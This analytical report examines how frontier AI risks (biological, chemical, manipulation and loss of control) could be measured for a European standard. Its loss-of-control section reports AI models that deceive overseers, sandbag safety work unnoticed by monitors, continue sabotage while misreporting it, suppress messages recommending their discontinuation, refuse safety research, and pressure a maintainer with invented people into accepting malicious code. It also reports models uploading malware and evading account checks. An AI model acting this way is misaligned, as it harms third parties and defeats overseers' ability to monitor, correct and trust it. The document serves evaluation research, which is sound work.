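Anthropic left several tests out of its Mythos Preview card because Opus 4.5 had already saturated them. Scores on the VCT still separate models and have room to rise, since the best Claude score is below 60%. But Anthropic's threshold for notable capability on the VCT is the experts' average, which its recent models exceed by more than 30 percentage points, so the threshold no longer separates them.

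Harder tests are not always better. Anthropic plans to retire a SecureBio test in which models try to get DNA designs past the checks that suppliers run on orders. Anthropic thinks the automatic grader may pass designs that wouldn't work and reject some that might. SecureBio called GPT-5.6 Sol's performance on this kind of task the most striking result of its assessment, but noted that the method the model found would be inconvenient in practice. When experienced evaluators disagree about how much a score matters, a committee should be slow to put the test in a standard.

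A standard should require new biological tests for a version of a model specialised in biology, because test results for the original model would miss the extra ability. For example, OpenAI built GPT-Rosalind-5.5 by training GPT-5.5 further, and it beats the original on beneficial biology tasks. OpenAI rates the specialised model "High", which is below "Critical", the top level on OpenAI's scale.

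Other biological AI tools do a single job, such as designing proteins, and probably don't count as general-purpose models under the AI Act. But a general-purpose model may be able to use or rebuild them. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered an average of 82% of such tools' published performance when working from scientific papers. A provider that tests its model without specialised tools could therefore underestimate what a skilled user would achieve.

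### Chemical, radiological and nuclear risk

The Code treats CBRN as one risk, but most of the testing concerns biology. Gupta and colleagues list ten earlier studies, nine of which dealt only or mainly with biology. Their own study, from Amazon, covers all four fields. In it, 527 people with limited training wrote attack plans, some with an unreleased model and some with only a search engine. Experts then graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

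To count as material uplift, an improvement had to be statistically significant, amount to at least 10% of the scale, and appear both in new plans and in revisions of old ones. Only the radiological plans met these criteria, by a small margin. Biology, which gets most of the testing effort, showed the least uplift. After Amazon added safety training and better filters, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in the radiological tests.

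The study is a good model for a standard in that Amazon fixed its criteria in advance, but its link to harm is much weaker. A further criterion is whether a plan would work reliably, and the researchers took its thresholds from past attacks and plots. The 2% threshold for radiological mass casualties rests on one case among 42 plots, and that case had 50 casualties, half the study's minimum for a mass-casualty attack. The criterion also covers only plans written with the model, so plans written without it might have passed too.

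Chemical testing relies heavily on a few people's judgement. AISI has its chemistry question set, but Anthropic assessed the chemical risk of Mythos Preview with two experts. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it zero out of four for uplift. With so few experts, adding or removing one could change the conclusion.

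Public evidence on nuclear risk is even thinner. Amazon's nuclear scenario covered stealing and smuggling material but left out weapon design. US law treats much information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone produces it, so a company can't publish an exam on the subject, and a European standards committee would have great difficulty checking one. A standard meant to cover "CBRN" would therefore mostly cover biology, and its title should probably reflect that.

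### How the biological tests measure up

The six criteria give different results for tests of models and for trials with people.

| Criterion | Question and protocol tests | Uplift trials |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed definition | Clear within each test | Varies from written plans to finished laboratory work |
| Internal validity | Good for expert-checked questions, doubtful for some automatic graders | Good design in the best trials, but usually too few people |
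| Reproducibility | Possible, but secrecy and different versions get in the way | Poor, since few teams have repeated a trial |
| Human reference point | Strong, with PhD-level baselines | Built in, but control groups get different resources |
| Link from score to harm | Weak, since high scores did not lead to laboratory success | Closer, but only through stand-ins |
| Lasting threshold | Poor, since models are far ahead of experts | No agreement on how much uplift is too much |

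Measurement of biological and cyber risk is mature in different ways, although the two are commonly ranked side by side. Biology has better human baselines: its main tests come with expert scores, whereas many cyber tasks have only estimates of how long a human would take. Cyber tests are more closely linked to harm, because a model that takes over a simulated network has carried out a version of the attack, while one that answers a virology question has only shown knowledge.

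A committee could standardise the question tests fairly soon. It could require providers to name the exact version, test the model without safeguards and with specialised tools, report expert scores under the same marking rules, and let an independent body hold the questions. The results would work best as a filter. A model that scored well below experts might need no further biological testing, while one that scored above them would need evidence from trials with human participants.

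Laboratory trials are slow and expensive. The laboratory sessions in Active Site's trial took about twice the Code's usual minimum of 20 working days, and such trials can't recruit thousands of people online as persuasion trials can. Running a new trial for every model is unrealistic, so providers may have to share one and use cheaper tests to judge whether a newer model's results are likely to differ.

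For any trial, a standard could already require a stated comparison group, a success measure chosen in advance, results for intermediate steps and a power calculation. It should also bar providers from presenting a non-significant result as evidence of safety unless the trial was large enough to detect an uplift that would matter. Otherwise, providers could pass most easily by testing very few people.

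## Harmful manipulation: large experiments, no agreed link to systemic harm

A persuasion trial takes each participant about ten minutes, compared with eight weeks for Active Site's laboratory trial in biology. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports more than 80,000 participants in two years of the institute's own studies. Such experiments measure quite precisely how far a model can shift someone's opinion in one conversation. However, the Code covers distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations and high-stakes decision-makers, and there is no agreed way to estimate that risk from opinion shifts in single conversations.

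### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

Suppose a company uses a chatbot to get people to move their pensions into a new fund. If the chatbot truthfully says that the fees are lower, it is persuading them. If it says the fees are lower when they aren't, it is deceiving them. If it plays on an elderly customer's fear of becoming a burden, many people would call that manipulation, even if every sentence is true.

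Researchers define manipulation differently. Simon's *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as bypassing that process through deception. Sabour, Liu and colleagues' *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) also counts exploiting people's cognitive biases and emotional vulnerabilities, which doesn't require lying. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) puts persuasion and manipulation in one category and treats a significant shift in opinion as success at both.

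The Code counts persuasion as manipulation only if it results in a "distortion", but it doesn't explain how to tell a distorted belief from a changed mind. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, with no consistent advantage for the truth. A model that talks people into a conspiracy theory could therefore get the same score on the usual measure of persuasion as one that talks them out of it.

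The Code's condition about targets is also hard to apply in some cases. AISI describes an incident in summer 2026 in which a model used social engineering to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code while it was trying to solve a cyber exercise. The maintainer is one person, but the code a maintainer approves may run on a great many computers. A standard would have to specify whether a maintainer counts as a high-stakes decision-maker.

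### How a persuasion experiment works

Participants rate their agreement with a statement, for example about a proposed tax, from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assign them to a conversation with a persuasive model or to a control group, and everyone rates the statement again. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so any difference between their final ratings comes from the conversation or from chance.

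Suppose both groups start at an average of 40. The persuasion group ends at 52 and the control group at 42. The effect is 10 points, not 12, because the control group moved by 2 points without any persuasion.

In some designs the control group also talks to a chatbot, but about something neutral, which removes any effect of chatting to a machine or answering the same question twice. Researchers may also contact everyone again weeks or months later to see how much of the effect remains. This also helps them check whether participants were only saying what researchers seemed to want to hear. People are unlikely to keep that up for months.

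### What makes a model persuasive

The largest study of this kind is Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which *Science* published in December 2025. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

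Facts, or claims that looked like facts, worked best. The average effect was 10.6 points when researchers told models to provide information, compared with 8.3 when the only instruction was to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to people's moral values did worse than that basic instruction. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

Personalisation mattered much less than many people had feared. Giving models information about the participant added 0.43 points on average, and no personalisation method added more than one point. The Code emphasises personalised targeting, so a committee that followed its wording closely might put a lot of effort into measuring something that has so far made little difference to political persuasion. Personalisation could still matter more in fraud, where a criminal can use details such as the name of the victim's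 bank.

The study also shows how much elicitation matters. The researchers trained a second model to pick, from at least 12 possible replies, the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, matching a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. A provider that tests its model with only a plain prompt could understate what a well-organised propagandist would achieve with it.

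### Models against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) also tested human experts. In the first three of its four experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policy issues by text, without being told whether they were talking to a person or a model. The control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

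| Persuader | Number of people | Shift compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points |

The models' effect was about 13 points. The models kept a clear lead over the debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, had done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. None of the human persuaders did reliably better than the models.

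The models lost their lead and did exactly as well as the coached debaters when the researchers held them to human speed and reply length. Without those limits, the models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The limit on reply length affects the result, as the token limit does in a cyber test, so a standard that left it open would let a provider choose whether its model looked superhuman or expert.

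Speed seems to help because it lets a model make more claims. The unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted ones about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the size of the effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

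In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, a model raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers by 7 pence. This is better evidence than a survey answer because people gave up real money. However, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not in the world* (Linch, 2026) points out that decisions about fractions of a pound may not generalise to larger ones. About four and a half months later, neither the model nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

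### One point or twenty-one

A weakness of nearly all these experiments is that the participants agreed to have the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion hidden in ordinary chatbot use. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second had an unmodified chatbot. The third had an unmodified chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

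Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political debate.

The lack of an agreed link between experimental results and systemic harm is a serious problem for setting a single threshold, such as classifying a model as dangerous if it can move opinion by 5 points.

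| Measurement | Shift | Above 5 points? |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 1 point | No |
| One open conversation in the same experiment | 21 points | Yes |
| Models in Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), straight after the conversation | 12.9 points | Yes |
| The same models, five to ten months later | 1.9 points | No |

A provider could therefore pass or fail by choosing the design or the date of the follow-up. Lowering the threshold to 1 point would cover every case in the table, but probably every capable chatbot too, so it wouldn't distinguish more dangerous models from less dangerous ones.

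The figures are also hard to compare because the first two are shifts on a yes-or-no question and the other two are shifts on a scale from 0 to 100. Even within the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the open conversation was 21 times as effective in percentage points but only about 11 times as effective in standard deviations (0.36 against 0.034), a difference that rounding only partly explains.

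The method with the smaller effect could still do more harm if it reaches more people. In one campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections, only 1.7% of targeted voters replied to an AI chatbot that texted them, according to press reports cited in Tadepalli (2026), *Where is all the AI persuasion?*. If everyone who replied had moved by 21 points, the average shift among all the targets would have been about 0.4 points. If half the electorate already used a covertly slanted chatbot that moved its users by 1 point, the average shift across the electorate would be 0.5 points. These calculations apply results about one economic policy to votes, so they are only illustrations.

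The covert case also involves a different attacker. An outside campaign can start an open conversation, but only someone who controls a chatbot's instructions or training can slant its answers for all users. That might be the provider itself, in which case the provider's own tests are a poor safeguard.

It is also unclear how much a chatbot's persuasiveness depends on whether people know it is trying to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent makes it less persuasive. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, found no detectable loss when participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. The two results may be compatible. The first study selected political issues on which models had previously been very persuasive, and one of its notices showed participants the chatbot's actual instructions.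 The second study's margin of error includes a loss of up to about 6 points, more than half of the usual effect. Since the Code's definition emphasizes influence that people can't reasonably detect, a standard should at least require evaluators to state what participants knew.

### From a conversation to systemic harm

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) offers one of the clearer ways to connect experimental results to systemic harm. It treats persuasion as two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Most experiments measure only acceptance. Simon reports the study's estimate that, once the cost of reaching people is included, chatbots cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. A saving of between a quarter and a half would matter to campaigns,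 but it is hardly evidence of a new kind of power over elections.

Cost per persuaded person would be a useful figure for a standard, much like cost per successful attack in cyber testing. But it depends on the country, the issue and the price of advertising, so a provider would have to update it often. It also doesn't distinguish between voters a chatbot persuaded with good reasons and those it persuaded with lies.

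Tadepalli argues that real-world evidence of AI persuasion is missing. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because many other things affect elections and an AI-generated advertisement is not a conversation. The low reply rate is more informative because it directly measures a step missing from the experiments.

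Researchers could learn more by testing persuasion on people who don't know they are in a study, but the best-known attempt shows why a standard can't require it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich ran 34 undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the more than 1,500 comments these accounts posted. The accounts adopted false identities, and Linch notes that one posed as a rape victim. The researchers also inferred users' age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their posting histories.

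Linch considers the experiment unethical but more realistic for that reason, since people who manipulate others for harmful ends won't follow research ethics either. The accounts, which used GPT-4o, ranked at the 98th percentile of real users at changing minds. When OpenAI had contractors rate the same model's arguments in the style of that forum, it ranked at about the 78th percentile. The two figures measure different things, so they can't show exactly how much an ethical test understates a model's ability, but the higher result in the unethical experiment is worrying.

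Evidence about high-stakes decision-makers is even harder to find. The persuasion trials mostly recruit ordinary members of the public, who may differ a lot from ministers, judges or bank executives who have advisers. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports on a study in which 86% of participants followed advice from Anthropic's model Claude, and only a small fraction acknowledged that it had played a role in their decision. The second finding is more worrying because people can't correct for an influence they don't notice. But following advice is often sensible, and the 86% figure measures influence only when compared with the share of people who would have made the same choice without the advice.

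### Tests without human participants

Human trials are fairly cheap, but a provider can't run one for every version of a model. Automated tests could cover some of the remaining versions, although they measure several different things.

One method replaces the human audience with another model. Shanghai AI Lab's test counts shifts in "human or model opinions". A simulated audience costs little, so an evaluator can repeat the test thousands of times. But the results predict harm to people only if models' opinions shift for the same reasons as people's do. A standard that allowed simulated audiences should require evaluators to compare them regularly with human trials.

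Another method is to test whether a model agrees to manipulate people. Costello and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories. In preparations for the study on disclosing persuasive intent, a version of GPT-5.6 refused to argue for a flat tax in 5 of 10 attempts. Refusing to promote a conspiracy theory prevents a likely harm, but refusing to defend a tax policy mostly makes the model less useful. Neither refusal shows that the model is unable to do the task.

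Automated tests can also target specific kinds of dishonesty. AISI has published RealityTest, which checks whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask, in five languages and in text and speech. A model that claims to be human deceives its user whether or not anyone changes their mind, so this test has a much clearer success condition than most.

The number of false claims in a persuasive conversation is perhaps the most useful automated measure. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o count the checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations, and on a sample its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. Judging whether claims are true is harder than counting them, so accuracy scores would need their own comparison with human experts. Such scores could distinguish two equally persuasive models that differ in accuracy, but would miss manipulation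 that relies on true statements.

### How developers treat manipulation

Developers disagree about whether to set a threshold. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories that its Preparedness Framework tracks. Under the revised framework, a tracked risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing dangers, and either sudden or irreversible. OpenAI chose to handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

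Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes contexts, and whose misuse could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. The company presented the addition as a way to apply its research on how generative AI manipulates people.

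The experiments partly support both companies. Persuasion is clearly measurable, but evidence that it leads to severe and sudden harm is weak, which fits OpenAI's decision. OpenAI's approach can also limit a campaign's reach, because a company can close the accounts behind it. But accounts are closed only after a model's release, and closing them doesn't work for open-weight models that people run on their own computers. Google DeepMind's threshold requires attention before release, but "substantially" could mean 2 points or 20. Both companies signed the Code, so they still need measurable tiers for manipulation, whatever their own frameworks track.

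Shanghai AI Lab set boundaries and applied them in July 2025. Most of the 18 models it tested fell into its yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, which calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release. None reached the yellow zone for cyber offence. The yellow rating for manipulation may reflect a broad definition as much as a dangerous ability, because the test counts any significant shift in opinion. A regulator that took these results at face value would have treated manipulation as more urgent than cyber offence.

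The Code's signatories have not settled the question together, and their taskforce was still discussing how to make risk scenarios concrete when it met the AI Office on 27 March 2026. For manipulation, a concrete scenario would have to specify the attacker, the targets, the channel, the number of people reached and the resulting harm. The taskforce's July discussion of real-world data, summarised by CADE, is especially relevant to manipulation because providers may be able to see how often people have political or financial conversations with their models, which laboratory experiments cannot show.

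### Strong trials, weak thresholds

Linch thinks humanity understands AI's persuasive abilities substantially less well than its cyber abilities. This seems right for manipulation in the broad sense, but the trials are stronger than that suggests. The *Science* study had about 500 times as many participants as Active Site's biological trial. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) estimated the models' lead over elite debaters at 4.6 points (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1), while the biological trial's results were consistent with models either helping or hindering. Manipulation should therefore rank above biology on internal validity, the reverse of the common ranking.

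Most of the large experiments studied persuasion. The randomised experiment by Sabour and colleagues directly studied manipulation in financial and emotional decisions, but it had only 233 participants.

Reproducibility is also better than the ranking suggests. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 people. The models beat standard campaign advertisements, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested different issues in a different country and also found that a Claude model consistently did best. However, several of the main studies share authors, so there are fewer independent teams than papers. AISI also doesn't release most of the transcripts, partly because others could use them to train more persuasive models.

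| Criterion | Manipulation tests in December 2026 | Clause a standard could contain now |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed definition | Weak, since most studies count any change of opinion | Name the belief or behaviour measured, and report false claims separately |
| Internal validity | Strong for persuasion, with large randomised trials | Require random assignment, a control conversation and an analysis plan fixed in advance |
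| Reproducibility | Fairly good, though several studies share authors | Record the prompt, issues, reply length and what participants knew |
| Human reference point | Strong for text conversations with strangers | Compare the model with a named group of human persuaders |
| Link from score to harm | Weak, since reach and lasting effects are uncertain | Repeat the measurement after at least a month and estimate how many people the method would reach |
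| Lasting threshold | None agreed, and models already beat human experts | Report results without a pass mark |

The follow-up clause would delay results, but a provider needn't wait for them before every release. It could run the full trial on one model, then use only the first part to check whether a newer version is noticeably more persuasive. A standard should also require at least one covert or long-term test alongside the usual open conversation, because open conversation is the form of influence that people can most easily notice and leave.

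## Loss of control: abilities can be tested, tendencies are harder to pin down

The model that pressed an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code in summer 2026 did so without being asked, so the incident belongs under loss of control as well as manipulation. Evaluators can test whether a model could escape human control much as they test hacking. It is harder to measure whether it would, because how often it misbehaves in one test is a poor guide to what it will do in the next situation.

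### From a small deviation to extinction

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a paper from AISI, defines loss of control more narrowly than the Code does: people irreversibly lose the ability to steer or restrict advanced AI, and the result could be catastrophic. Anthropic, in a 2025 risk report, instead uses the term "sabotage risk" for autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. That excludes flattering users, cheating on coding tests and harm that a person intended.

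Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) puts such meanings on one scale. Apollo, which tests models for deception, reviewed 130 works and extracted 12 concrete scenarios. It compared them by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the harm once it has started, and arrived at three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, but less than US agencies require before they call something a national-level event.
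- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and ends in human extinction.

On this scale, the incident with the maintainer was a Deviation. Järviniemi and colleagues' definition would exclude it, but under the Code it is at least evidence of a source of risk. The difference matters for a standard because evaluators can count only Deviations and staged versions of them, and nobody knows how well their frequency predicts anything worse.

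Apollo considers a capability-based approach too immature for systematic governance. It would rather limit where people use a system, what it can do there and what it may do without human approval. That is sensible for a hospital or a power company. But a provider whose customers build their own products controls only some of these factors, and Article 55 requires it to evaluate the model.

### Whether a model could

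Tests of self-replication break the process into parts. RepliBench, which AISI published in 2025, has tasks in four areas: obtaining money and computing power, copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of a company's systems, installing them on another computer, and keeping them running there. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did well on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when it had ten attempts, but it struggled with identity checks. By the end of that year, AISI had reported success rates above 60% for two leading models. A newer test, SandboxEscapeBench, measures whether agents can break out of the sealed software environments that evaluators run them in, according to AISI.

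Some evidence has since come from real events. In one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address and couldn't pay for one, so it found another way to open an account. Opening an account despite a real company's checks is one small part of what a self-replicating model would have to do.

Tests of AI research ability give a model an engineering problem, such as making a training program run faster, and a computer measures the result. In RE-Bench, a 2024 test from METR, agents scored well above human experts when both had two hours, but the experts were slightly ahead when both had eight. Those agents are long out of date, but the comparison still shows that a claim to "match human researchers" means little unless it states a time limit. In a more recent result of a similar kind, GPT-5.6 Sol rebuilt biological AI tools from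 scientific papers.

All these tests have the strengths of cyber tests, because a computer can check whether the weights arrived or the program got faster. Their shared weakness is that nobody has agreed which abilities, at what level, would add up to a loss of control.

Ability tests also assume that the model is trying. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research tasks and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. If a model can hold back unnoticed, a low score may reflect unwillingness, and better prompts won't necessarily fix that. The results of cyber and biological tests therefore also depend partly on a propensity, which the common ranking treats as one of the hardest things to measure.

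### Whether it would

A propensity test gives a model an opportunity to act against people's wishes without telling it to. In one of Järviniemi and colleagues' scenarios, the model decides which workplace messages a chief executive should see, and one of the messages recommends discontinuing the model. In another, the model filters spam, and an AI-related security alert arrives. The researchers defined failure separately for each scenario, for example as suppressing the relevant message. A second model judged every transcript against the definition for its scenario.

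They call these failures "unsanctioned" rather than "misaligned" because "misaligned" suggests that the model has different values from the people it works for, when it may simply have misunderstood.

AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes a larger set of 297 scenarios in which models work as research agents inside an AI company. Some of the research would threaten the tested model's continued operation. AISI tested four Claude models and found no unprompted sabotage. The judging model flagged a few cases, but staff read them and found that all were false positives.

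Such mistakes matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose one run in 1,000 contains real sabotage, and a judge catches it but also wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless runs. The judge will flag about six runs in every 1,000, and five of them will be false alarms. A provider would overstate the rate of sabotage about sixfold if it published the raw figure, and would miss the real case if it dismissed all the flags as noise.

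*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier round in which AISI also found no confirmed sabotage, but models frequently refused to help with safety research. The two newest models in the later round, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, almost never refused.

AISI also ran a harsher test, which starts the model partway through sabotage that another model has begun. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. When Mythos Preview continued after a history that included reasoning about sabotage, its account to the user disagreed with its own reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A model could take over another model's work in a real company, but it is an open question, as AISI acknowledges, whether models that continue sabotage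 are also more likely to start it.

### How the setting moves the rate

Järviniemi and colleagues studied what makes unsanctioned behaviour more or less common. They varied 12 features of their 11 scenarios independently and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. Six were "strategic", meaning they changed what a model with its own goals would gain or risk by misbehaving. Examples are a threat to replace the model and a conflict between its goal and its users' goals. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant text and an explicit instruction not to do anything people would disapprove of.

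The researchers then fitted a logistic regression:

P(unsanctioned act) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁ − c₂ − … − c₁₂))

Here b sets the starting rate for a given model and scenario, and each c is the effect of one feature. Each feature therefore multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by a fixed amount. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* found that giving the model a goal and adding a goal conflict each multiplied the odds by roughly 1.5. Together they would multiply the odds by about 2.25, which would raise the rate of misbehaviour from 1% to 2.2%, or from 30% to 49%, depending on the starting rate.

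Strategic features explained about half of the variation that the 12 features accounted for, and between 30% and 70% for most individual models. So the models behaved partly as if they were pursuing goals of their own, but the wording of their instructions mattered about as much. Whether misbehaving would achieve anything made little difference, which is some evidence against calculated scheming. The researchers caution that their scenarios may have made this feature too subtle for the models to notice.

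Irrelevant text is a bigger worry for a standards committee, because adding more of it made Anthropic's models misbehave more often and Meta's less often. A committee could change how the two companies compare by choosing longer or shorter emails for its scenarios.

The absolute rates are even harder to interpret, because the first versions of the scenarios mostly produced no unsanctioned behaviour and the researchers changed them until some appeared. Choosing scenarios this way can also make comparisons misleading. A researcher who searches for a threat scenario in which a model misbehaves, and then removes the threat, should expect less misbehaviour even if the threat never mattered. Similarly, if someone tosses 50 coins ten times each, picks one that came up heads nine times and moves it to another table, it will probably come up heads fewer times in the next ten tosses, even though the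 table has no effect.

To reduce this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their changes on randomly chosen models and combinations of features. That makes the comparisons between features more trustworthy, but the researchers still adjusted the scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates don't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

Some of the behaviour may also be harmless. The newest Claude models in the study reacted strongly to goal conflict in a scenario about buying computer chips, where they failed to send an urgent email that the user had asked for. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the models had often asked the user for clarification first, as a careful human assistant might.

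### No events in a thousand trials

If the true rate of some behaviour is p, the chance of seeing none of it in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If 1,000 trials produce no event, p is about 0.3%. A model with that rate would misbehave about 3,000 times in a million uses. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million trials without an event. At $10 a run, roughly the average for AISI's large-budget cyber runs, testing one model would cost $30 million.

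The trials must also be independent, and repeats of one scenario usually aren't. Suppose the 1,000 trials are 100 runs in each of ten scenarios, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.1. The standard correction divides 1,000 by 1 + 99 × 0.1, leaving the equivalent of about 92 independent trials, and the upper limit rises from 0.3% to more than 3%. For the same reason, 628,653 samples from 11 scenarios are very informative about those scenarios but much less informative about others. A provider that wants a lower limit should generally add scenarios before adding repeats.

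Monitoring real use can measure much lower rates than laboratory tests can. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for Mythos Preview, lists attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses and clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002%. Establishing the second figure in a laboratory would take about 1.5 million trials with no clearly dishonest behaviour. But these rates cover only detected behaviour, and the true rates are higher if the monitor misses cases. OpenAI added a similar caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, saying that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

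### The incidents of 2026

AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes what happened in July. AISI ran a cyber exercise 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | Approximate 95% interval |
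|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |

In the worst run, Mythos 5 invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The intervals treat the runs as independent, but they weren't entirely, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. An error in the task instructions also made some runs look unsolvable by permitted means, though the model misbehaved in some runs without that error.

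Anthropic's four incidents, the last of which it found in August, involved four Claude models in seven runs of cyber exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was part of the exercise and attacked it.

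Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never run a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that an earlier model's most concerning behaviour appeared only once Anthropic's staff were using it under monitoring. The institute concludes that tests before release are necessary but can't be the main means of control.

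The same incidents also show how much a rate depends on its denominator. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, so the seven runs amount to roughly one in 69 million. But when it rebuilt the circumstances in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The rates differ because the simulation nearly always gave the model an opportunity to take such an action, and most of the transcripts did not. Neither figure measures risk without an estimate of how often such opportunities arise in real use.

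Public reports can't show how often models scheme, because the total number of conversations is unknown. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience found nearly 700 incidents of scheming among more than 18,000 conversations that people had shared on X, according to *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Credible incidents rose 4.9-fold between October 2025 and March 2026. But people share the conversations that surprise them, and more people may have been using agents by March, so the increase is weak evidence that models became worse behaved.

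### Models that suspect a test

The most common objection to propensity tests is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. AISI found that all the models in its sabotage study could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked. That doesn't prove that they noticed without being asked, or that noticing changed what they did. Järviniemi and colleagues looked for models that raised the suspicion of being tested without being asked, and found that the Claude 4.5 family did so most often. They could check only the models whose reasoning they could consistently read, and outside evaluators often lack that access.

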